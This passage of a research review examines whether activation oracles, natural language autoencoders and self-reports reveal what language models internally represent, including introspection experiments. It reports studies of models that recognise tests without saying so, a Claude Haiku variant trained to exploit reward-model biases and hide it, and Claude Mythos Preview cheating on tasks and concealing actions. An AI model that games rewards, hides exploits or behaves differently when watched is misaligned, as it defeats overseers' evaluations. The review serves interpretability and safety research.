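Some evidence suggests that better training helps. *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles can recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning has added to a model, even when the input text contains no trace of them. The facts include biographical knowledge, a kind of knowledge on which Li and colleagues' verbalizers scored zero.

In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used a model trained to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without saying it. They gave the oracle activations from the marker that opens the model's reply and asked, "What is the secret word?" The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tests of this general kind, which involved hidden knowledge or harmful tendencies.

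The secret word isn't in the input, so an oracle can't find it by recovering the input. The oracle is also unlikely to have learned the word in training, because Karvonen and colleagues trained it on the original model, before the fine-tuning that added the secret. The activations are the only plausible source, so these results are good evidence that a verbalizer can convey privileged information. However, each of these models has one secret, which is the same in every conversation and was the purpose of its fine-tuning. Information that is present only briefly, such as uncertainty about one step of a calculation, may be much harder to find.

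### Text inversion

*current activation oracles are hard to use* tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models on states that change from one text to the next. The main concern is text inversion, where an oracle answers a question by recovering the text near the activation. Suppose a model writes "I should check the modular arithmetic. Wait," and the oracle reports that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic. The answer is right and comes from the activations, but anyone could get it by reading the sentence.

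The researchers designed three tasks in which recovering nearby text would not help. In the first, Qwen had to solve arithmetic problems without writing any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the answer from Qwen's activations before Qwen gave it. The oracle suggested "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369. This may be partly because Qwen hadn't worked out the answer yet, in which case its activations wouldn't contain it.

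Another task used questions on which Qwen changed its answer to suit the user's stated preference, then wrote reasoning that never mentioned the user. The oracle had to tell these responses from responses to prompts without such a preference. Its AUROC was 0.60 when it had the activations from the whole response, but with only 20 prompts, this could easily be chance. A probe reached 0.77, but that figure is too high because the researchers tested the probe on its own training data.

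The most informative task tested the oracle on identical phrases from different problems. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, and collected 54 phrases that appeared in Qwen's reasoning about both problems in a pair, such as "That means we only need to". For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same classification in both contexts. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

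The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. They then took cases the oracle had got right and edited the earlier reasoning so that Qwen would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the examined tokens the same.

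In one case, Qwen was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The researchers replaced an algebraic identity in its reasoning with a check of the last digit, and the oracle's answer changed accordingly. But the words "units digit" appeared just before the point where the oracle read the activations. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly after an edit, it repeated a keyword from the text just before that point.

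### Removing the activations

An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. The researchers tested for this by asking the same question with and without activations. Any answer the oracle can give without them must come from the question or its own weights.

They tried this on topics that Qwen models censor, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle's answers included hidden facts that appeared to come from the activations, but they often included more when it was given no activations. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen, so its weights already contained the facts, and its training as an oracle had apparently weakened the censorship. An ordinary copy of Qwen given the transcript did about as well as the oracle on most prompts, and sometimes better.

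*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of the study, recommends making this comparison standard, along with tasks that text inversion cannot solve. It also lists settings in which the oracles did show some signal:

- **Choosing between reasons for backtracking.** With four options to choose from, the oracle was right on 66% of 15 questions, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at that point. That is a difference of about three questions.
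- **Predicting neighbouring words.** The oracle scored 45% on the words before an activation, against 19.5% for a language model that saw only the text at that position. Since most of the oracle's training was on this task, the result mainly confirms that it is good at text inversion.
- **Detecting steering.** The researchers added a "pirate" direction to Qwen's activations. At a low strength, the output was almost identical to normal and a language model that read it noticed nothing, but the oracle detected the change.

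Of the three results, the steering result is the best evidence that the oracle can report information that isn't in the text. But it is an easy case, because the researchers put a single strong concept into the activations, and role-playing as a pirate is close to the examples in LatentQA's training data.

Some of these problems may be fixable. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training data, supplied activations from more layers and altered how the oracle receives them. They report that the oracle became substantially easier to use but only marginally more capable. They too found that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate.

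### What a rebuilt activation proves

If a researcher asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the question suggests an answer. When an NLA's description mentions Russian, it is more persuasive because no question suggested it.

Its training, however, rewards only reconstruction, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the description correctly. Suppose "reward" and "penalty" were swapped in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before it started. The reconstructed activations and the score would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would mistake rewards for penalties and penalties for rewards.

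Something similar can happen in practice, though the result is less clear-cut. The same paper describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started an NLA on deliberately implausible descriptions. It ended up explaining 68% of the variance, against 70% for a standard NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions were better than that but still contained many invented claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. General themes were more often right than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes. They also checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, as the explanations made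 of pixels did. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was mostly using their ordinary meaning.

The descriptions did better on five benchmarks as training went on, which suggests that they became more informative. One benchmark tested whether they revealed facts about the user that the text implied. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all five. They use the benchmarks only to compare NLAs with each other, and their evidence that NLAs reveal more than the text comes from other experiments.

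### Evaluation awareness that the model does not mention

A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use. Developers usually look for this by searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests, but finding none is ambiguous. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When evaluators asked after the conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought up the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

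Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for this unverbalized evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as aware if the description at any of them indicated that the model recognised a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. To check the measure, they made three changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion, each of which rules out a different alternative explanation.

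**Comparing tests with real use.** Only 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This rules out a verbalizer that mentions tests at random, because if even 1% of descriptions did so, about 40% of transcripts would have at least one such description among their 50. Text inversion is still possible. Exam questions are recognisable from their wording, and some descriptions named a well-known coding benchmark, so the verbalizer could have been recognising the prompt.

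The researchers steered the model by adding a direction associated with testing to its activations, or subtracting it, without changing the prompt. On all six evaluations in the main experiment, adding the direction raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it. A verbalizer that only recovered the prompt could not produce this pattern. However, the researchers derived the direction by comparing a prompt that announced a test with one that did not. Adding it therefore puts a trace of such an announcement into the activations, and the verbalizer may only be describing that trace.

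Claude rewrote the prompts for 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although some of the changes were within the noise. Since the task was the same, the subject matter alone can't explain the earlier results. But the wording had changed, and a reader of the prompts would have noticed that too.

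The experiments provide good evidence that the descriptions contain information that isn't in the model's self-report. The evidence that they contain information that isn't in the transcript is weaker, because the prompts contained many of the same clues. Šekrst and Geld object that the state may be a response to artificial wording, and this objection applies to all three changes.

The measure also missed some obvious cases. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA detected awareness less often than a text search did. This was partly because the measure sampled only 50 tokens from a long response, but even the descriptions of tokens next to these statements showed no awareness.

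Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply the missing ground truth. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. A system prompt reminded it that it belonged to a family of models that did this. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in 14.8% of ordinary conversations. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate in ordinary conversations to 62.1%, so the sign was not just a response to the exam format.

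The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations before it appeared, using ten probes, activation oracles and a method that translates activations into likely words. None reliably did better than chance. The sign is an imperfect label, since the model learned it through fine-tuning and may sometimes use it out of habit. Donnelly and colleagues did not list NLAs among the methods they tested, so it is unknown how well an NLA would do. But the poor results are a reason for caution about any measure of evaluation awareness that lacks labels for individual prompts.

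### Editing a description to change behaviour

The reconstructor makes another kind of test possible. A researcher can edit a description, turn both versions back into activations and add the difference to the model. If AR is the reconstructor, z the original description and z′ the edited one, the direction is

Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z)

Opus 4.6 usually completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit". At the end of the couplet's first line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, changed related words such as "carrot", and added the resulting direction to the model's activations at that point in the text. At a high enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and ended it with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

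This shows that the description is connected to something the model uses. But a direction that just makes "mouse" more likely in any context might have had the same effect.

A second edit is harder to explain that way. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus usually gave an even number, but when the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, it gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't favour any particular number, so the model must have used the altered information to choose. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but question whether it is a belief, since a prompt saying that even numbers were penalised might have the same effect.

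Neither edit shows that the rest of the description was true. An invented detail that appears in both z and z′ will largely cancel in the subtraction, so a description full of errors could still yield a useful direction. The results of the reward experiment also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through the public version of Opus 4.6.

### A hypothesis confirmed in the training data

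Some early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

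The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's supposed native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that the training data contained prompts that had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language, and they later found such data. Because the data existed independently of the NLA, finding it is much stronger evidence than another plausible description would be. It supports their explanation of where the behaviour came from, but not every claim in the descriptions. Someone who saw only the Russian reply might also have checked for bad translations, but would not have known how early the model started to lean towards Russian.

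In a larger test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented study of biases in reward models, the systems that grade AI answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, sometimes because a description named the invented study.

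However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned from the same documents. As with the oracles and censored topics, it could have been drawing on its own knowledge. One result suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on a later layer of the same model, its descriptions mentioned specific biases but not reward models. If the verbalizer's own knowledge were enough to produce the descriptions, the choice of layer shouldn't have mattered so much. Running the same verbalizer without activations would be a more direct check.

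### Later tests of NLAs

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether descriptions from released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B help a reader tell true statements from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a true account of some aspect of the conversation and several false versions with one or two details changed. A judge then had to pick the true account using either the NLA's description or the transcript.

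The paper measures how much the evidence improves the judge's score over irrelevant evidence, as a share of the largest possible improvement. If the judge scores 0.60 with irrelevant evidence and 0.65 with the description, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 12.5%. The gain from descriptions was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% from the transcript. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, so they preserved the general subject but lost most of the details.

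The transcript was bound to do better in that comparison, because it determines which account is true. The paper therefore also tested whether descriptions could identify if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript. Rerunning the model without the hint determined the correct label. A linear probe found this information in the activations of both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. In this case, the activations contained information that the text did not, and the verbalizer failed to describe it.

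*Would this change your answer?* tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B was asked about a function that picks random numbers and misdescribed it in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. It always had the transcript, and in some runs it could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into labelled features.

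None of the tools made the predictor more accurate, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The tools corrected some answers but misled the predictor about as often. One reason is that the descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

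The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models with planted secrets. The results are compatible, because finding a secret that fine-tuning has spread through a model is a different task from predicting the effect of one edit. The baseline was also strong, since Opus 4.8 can infer a lot from a transcript alone.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, show that the usefulness of a description depends on its reader. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and asked Qwen to judge a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it read the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either. The descriptions made information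 in the text easier for Qwen to use, but a stronger reader did not need them.

More training does not reliably solve these problems. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that standard NLA training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final phase in which a language model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they used this scoring throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

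They also tracked several abilities during training, all of which improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions got better at revealing secret words but worse at revealing when a book was written and how Qwen had solved a math problem, even though the reconstruction score kept rising.

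## When a self-report is itself inferred from the model's outputs

Suppose a model has written three irritable replies and a user asks about its mood. The model can answer "irritable" by rereading its replies, just as the user could. The answer may be right, but it doesn't show that the model can report on its own internals. If a researcher then uses the answer to check a probe or an activation description, they are only comparing the tool with another reading of the same text. Psychologists have long had to separate introspection from this kind of inference.

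### People explaining their own judgments

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often explain their judgments by applying common beliefs about cause and effect, not by observing their own thinking. It describes an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre and rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. Five factors varied between readers: whether the applicant was physically attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee at her interview or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women then said how each factor had influenced each rating, and the researchers calculated the actual influences by comparing ratings between groups.

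Another group, the observers, never saw a file and only answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. The table gives the correlations.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual influences |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

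The readers were very accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual influences. On the other three ratings, the two groups made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same theories, such as that good credentials suggest intelligence. They proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation.

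That is a reasonable standard of evidence, but a person whose report is no more accurate than the observers' guesses may still have introspected. A reader could notice that the credentials had impressed her, and an observer could correctly guess that they would. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the test is confounded if similarity between the two groups counts as evidence against introspection. Each correlation in the table also compares averages for only five details, so it can't show whether particular readers knew what had influenced them.

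In another reply, the psychologist Peter White argued that people report more accurately when they remember the events involved, but *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalyzed his data and found no evidence for this.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and nobody mentioned its position. On the paper's view, the shoppers could have been aware of their decision-making without knowing that position had affected it. Similarly, a model might correctly report that it was leaning towards an answer without being able to identify a hint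 as the cause.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave the observers much more information. In one of their studies, participants made 100 choices between homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices, allowing for the shortcuts people take. Across all the paper's studies, only 40% of participants weighed every attribute, although earlier research had assumed that everyone does.

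The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80. Many participants had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the average was still 0.75 when they were excluded. In a similar study of choices between films, the average correlation for all participants was 0.57. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and had a financial incentive to be accurate described that person's decision-making less accurately than the person did.

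This is good evidence that people have information their choices don't reveal, but that information need not come from observing the decision as it happens. Someone who has lived beside a main road may already know that they hate traffic. Nisbett and Wilson also allowed for such private knowledge.

### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets four criteria for saying that a model is introspectively aware of an internal state.

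- **Accuracy.** The model's description of the state must be correct.
- **Grounding.** The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to say so is accurate, but its answer is not grounded.
- **Internality.** The state's influence on the description must not pass through text the model has already written.
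- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must represent the fact that it is in the state before or while it reports it. A model with an artificial impulse to say "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered the impulse at all.

The internality criterion excludes the irritable model at the start of this section, even though its answer may meet the first two criteria. The irritability caused the replies, which caused the answer, and a different mood would have led to a different answer. Lindsey's example is a model that notices its earlier responses were unusual and infers that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules. Such a model may be useful, but someone reading the same responses could reach the same conclusion.

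Lindsey doesn't count a model's description of itself as a demonstration of introspection if it can be inferred from the model's earlier outputs. The model might still have produced the description from its internal state, just as a person can know they are angry without looking in a mirror. An experiment therefore has to remove the clues from the text before it can distinguish introspection from inference.

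Internality is also a narrower requirement than privileged information. It rules out self-reports inferred from the model's outputs, but not those inferred from its input. If a user writes "this is a test", the model can report that it thinks it is being tested, but anyone who read the message could infer the same thing.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey creates a state that the text doesn't reveal by putting it into the model directly. The method, concept injection, starts with a list of 50 words. For each word, Lindsey records the model's activations just before it responds to "Tell me about [word]", then subtracts the average activations for other words. The result is a direction in the activations that roughly represents the concept.

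Lindsey then tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and asks whether it detects one. On some trials, Lindsey adds the direction for a concept to the activations while the model reads and answers the question, and on the others adds nothing.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and less often at other settings. With no injection, the production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

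The timing of the detection matters for internality because an injected direction also makes a model more likely to write words related to the concept. Suppose Lindsey injects "ocean" and the model starts to talk about waves, then says that it detects a thought about the sea. It could have inferred this from its own mention of waves. If it begins by saying that it notices an injected thought, it hasn't yet written anything from which it could infer the injection. Lindsey counts only trials in which the model reports the detection before it mentions the concept.

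Even when a trial succeeds, the rest of the model's answer may be unreliable. In one case, the model described a thought about shouting as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that it may invent such details.

Lindsey also tested several less interesting explanations. Injection didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", as it should have if it made the model agree with anything. To test whether the model claimed to detect a thought because this gave it an excuse to talk about the concept, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18% of trials.

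Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier activations when they judge their own outputs. Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, then replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. It could have worked this out from the text alone, because "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence.

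Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the "bread" direction added before the reply. The model more often claimed to have meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Adding the direction after the reply had no similar effect. Since the text was the same each time, the model must have been using something from its earlier activations. Its answer was still false, because it had never chosen the word.

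### Does injection only make the model less certain?

*Introspection or entropy?*, a post about experiments on 14 open models, offers a simpler explanation. Injection may disturb a model's calculations and make it less certain of every answer. A model that would otherwise confidently deny an injected thought would then become more likely to say "yes", whether or not it has detected anything.

Lindsey's test with unrelated questions could miss this effect because it counted only the answers the model gave. The post instead measures the log-odds of "yes" over "no", which are 0 when the two are equally likely. Suppose the log-odds start at −4 for "Do you detect an injected thought?" and at −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", and injection adds 6 to both. The probability of "yes" rises from 2% to 88% for the first question and from almost nothing to 2% for the second. Someone who counted answers would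 conclude that injection had affected only the first question.

On average across the 14 models, injection shifted answers to the two kinds of question by about the same amount, but the models differed widely. In Qwen-1.7B, injection moved answers to the question about injected thoughts 4.1 further towards "yes" than answers to the factual questions, while in Qwen-32B it moved them 2.8 less. The post attributes much of the variation to how confident a model was before the injection. The explanation predicts that injection will push models towards "no" when the correct answer is "yes", as in "Is the Earth round?". This happened in several models, but not all.

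The post also tested whether the models knew which concept was present. It asked about one concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept or an unrelated one. No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the injected concept matched the question. The post points out that a model can still name the right concept because the injection is still active while the model writes, which makes the concept's name more likely.

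That would explain the naming better than the detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Lederman and Mahowald in which detection and identification appeared to be separate abilities. Models could detect that something was wrong but often made up what it was. Such a model would fail the matching test even if it had detected a real disturbance. Lindsey's results also suggest that detection doesn't depend only on the size of the disturbance. Opus 4.1 noticed random directions only when they were much stronger than concepts, and even then it noticed only 9 out of 100.

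The most direct way to address the problem of naming is to switch off the injection before the model replies. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues did this in *Latent Introspection* (2026), using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept only into an earlier part of the conversation, so any effect on the answer had to come from the activations the model had stored there. In a comment under the post, their team argues that the only plausible way for the model to name the concept correctly is to introspect on those stored activations.

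When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts into the model, it denied by default that anything had happened. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity to injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. The information its answers gave about which concept had been injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, about a third of the log₂ 9 (about 3.2) bits that perfect identification would give. A general loss of confidence couldn't explain this increase, because it wouldn't indicate which concept had been injected.

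This supports the view that models can sometimes report on earlier internal states, but it doesn't settle what happened in Lindsey's experiment, where the injection stayed on. It also shows how much a self-report can leave out. Even when the model denied the injection, its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting it, which weakened in the final layers before it answered.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

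Another way to look for privileged self-knowledge, closer to Nisbett and Wilson's comparison, is to test whether a model predicts its own responses to prompts more accurately than a second model does. As Lindsey recounts, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations and fine-tuned other models to predict the same behaviour. The models predicted themselves better than the other models did.

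Training the other models too is an important control, because fine-tuning can teach a model facts about its behaviour that any other model could learn. Research on people has the same problem. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out that when training makes people's reports more accurate, researchers still have to rule out that people only got better at inferring what their minds do. It suggests training people on something unrelated to the process they will report on, such as mindfulness meditation.

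Song and colleagues object that a model may predict itself well because nothing else resembles it as closely. Suppose one other model gives the same answers as Llama 60% of the time and predicts Llama's answers with 50% accuracy, while a more similar model gives the same answers 80% of the time and reaches 60% accuracy. If the trend continues, a model that always agreed with Llama should reach 70%. Llama would have to predict its own answers with more than 70% accuracy to show an advantage that similarity doesn't explain. Song and colleagues found no such advantage.

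Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than others do and attributes this to a model's access to the concepts it has learned, but does not conclude that the model is aware of its own processing. The benefit may also be small, since in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, models' own explanations helped predict their answers only slightly more than other models' explanations did.

Concept injection can test whether a model has access to what is happening in one particular run, while self-prediction may show only that the model knows its general tendencies. An identical copy of the model, given the same prompt, should predict the original's behaviour as well as the original can, because the two have the same weights. But if a researcher injects a concept into only one of them, the other can't detect it by reading the conversation.

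Plunkett and colleagues tested knowledge of such tendencies with a method similar to the study of people choosing homes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights, and it could then report those weights without seeing any of its choices. Because the model didn't infer the weights from outputs in the conversation, its reports gave readers new information. However, the developer, or anyone else with the fine-tuning data, could have worked out the same weights.

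The failure that Song and colleagues found may be limited to some topics. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) describes it as a failure to introspect on knowledge of grammar, which leaves open whether models can introspect on other things.

### Checking probes and self-reports against each other

Researchers who doubt a model's self-reports may check them with a probe. This check is circular if they trained the probe on the same kind of self-report.

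Suppose a researcher asks a model after each of 1,000 conversations whether it was confused. It really was confused in 100 of them, but it says "yes" after the 300 conversations with long messages, and message length has nothing to do with confusion. The results are:

| | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Confused | 30 | 70 |
| Not confused | 270 | 630 |

The model was confused in 10% of the conversations where it said "yes" and in 10% of those where it said "no", so its answers carry no information about confusion. The researcher trains a probe to predict the answers from the activations. The probe learns to detect long messages and agrees with 98% of the answers on new conversations. This agreement can't confirm that the answers are accurate, because the probe was trained to reproduce them, including the mistakes.

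Martorell and Bianchi avoided this form of circularity when they tested whether models can rate their own "emotive" states. For their main model, Llama 3.2 3B, they built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To make the wellbeing probe, they had the model answer neutral questions, such as how photosynthesis works, under one instruction that made it happy and another that made it sad. They labeled the answers by instruction, without using anything the model said about itself, and took the direction between the average activations for the two sets of answers as the probe.

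The researchers then generated 40 conversations of ten turns each, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. After each turn, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so the model's previous ratings were never in its context. They took the probe reading from the model's last response, before adding the question.

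The model tended to give the same few numbers every time, so Martorell and Bianchi used the probability of each digit to calculate an average:

rating = Σ i × P(i), for i from 0 to 9

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 8, it will normally answer 7, but its calculated rating is 7.4. The table shows the rank correlations between these ratings and the probes.

| State | All turns | First turn only |
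|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Wellbeing | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Impulsivity | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Focus | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The first turn matters because two quantities that both rise over a conversation will be correlated even if neither affects the other. All the correlations except the one for focus were also statistically significant on that turn. Random directions in the activations had correlations of only −0.11 to 0.17 with the ratings, so the results depended on the particular directions the probes used.

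The probe and the rating could still have a common source in the text. Martorell and Bianchi averaged the probe's output over the words of the model's last response, which was also in the model's context when it gave the rating. If the response was cheerful, both the probe and the rating could reflect its wording. They accept that some of the information in the ratings may come from the conversation, but their main experiments don't include a text-only baseline, such as another model's rating of how happy the assistant seems.

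Their strongest evidence comes from steering. They kept the conversation the same and added the probe's direction to the activations or subtracted it. The ratings moved as expected for all four states. Between the strongest subtraction and the strongest addition, ratings of focus, interest and wellbeing changed by 1.5 to 3.2 points. Since the text hadn't changed, the model can't have inferred the difference from it.

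That shows grounding, but the ratings may still fail the criterion of metacognitive representation. A direction that makes a model write happily may also make it choose a happy-sounding number, just as an impulse to say "love" can lead it to use that word when completing a sentence about what it is thinking. The question is about the quality the researchers added, so the model can answer without separately recognizing its state.

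The study's comparison of models of different sizes has a milder form of circularity. Martorell and Bianchi dropped two combinations of model and state in which steering moved the rating the wrong way, because they thought the probe might be faulty. But the model might have been unable to report that state, in which case the failure belongs in the results. The table shows the average share of the variation in the ratings that the probes explained.

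| Llama model | After exclusions | All four states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The upward trend remains when the average includes all four states, but the largest model's lead is much smaller. For that model, the probes explained at least 90% of the variation for wellbeing and interest, but less than 1% for focus and impulsivity.

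Martorell and Bianchi argue that agreement between a probe and a self-report should increase confidence in both. This is true if they tend to make different mistakes. The agreement is much less convincing if both follow the tone of the conversation, because the tone alone could make them agree.

Steering changes the model's state while keeping the text the same. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) changed the text instead. It asked three open models what they would say if a researcher steered them towards a named emotion, such as joy. Some prompts also included example answers produced by steering towards a different emotion, such as anger.

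The examples pulled the models' reports towards the wrong emotion, by about 6% to 14% of the distance the paper uses as its scale. Correctly labelling where the examples came from largely removed the pull. The paper concludes that an accurate report may depend on the prompt rather than the state it describes, so researchers should vary the prompt before trusting the report. However, the reporting model was not being steered. It had to imagine a state it wasn't in, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how well it could report a state it was in.

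### Emotions or situations

Even if a probe and a self-report both respond to something inside the model, their shared label may be wrong. Sofroniew and colleagues found directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotions, using stories about characters who felt them. Anthropic later used such "emotion vectors" to study misbehaviour in Claude Mythos Preview. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, asks whether these vectors track anything like emotions, or instead track situations, such as having few options left, that people tend to describe in emotional language.

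For example, the "desperation" vector became more active while Mythos Preview was failing at a task and less active once the model found a way forward, even if that was cheating. Desperation may have driven the model to cheat. The vector may also have tracked a lack of options, in which case its activity fell because the model had found one.

Peiris finds the second account more natural, partly because when the model tried to prove something unprovable, its vectors for hope and satisfaction became more active as it presented a final, incorrect proof. That isn't strong evidence, since people can also be pleased with a wrong proof. It is harder to interpret the finding by Sofroniew and colleagues that steering the model towards desperation made it cheat more, although its writing showed no sign of desperation.

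Peiris proposes separating the two accounts by applying emotion vectors to episodes in which the model concealed its actions. Anthropic had reported other internal features for those episodes, including ones associated with concealment and strategic manipulation, but not emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while those features were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss behaviour that matters for safety. Flat readings wouldn't show what the vectors track when they are active, so Peiris also suggests re-examining the task failures to see whether features associated with cheating become active before the desperation vector does.

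Asking the model whether it is desperate wouldn't show whether the vector tracks an emotion or only the situation. The model learned to describe its circumstances from human writing, in which people who run out of options often say they are desperate. It might therefore report desperation, in agreement with the vector, in either case.

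## How to test for information beyond the self-report

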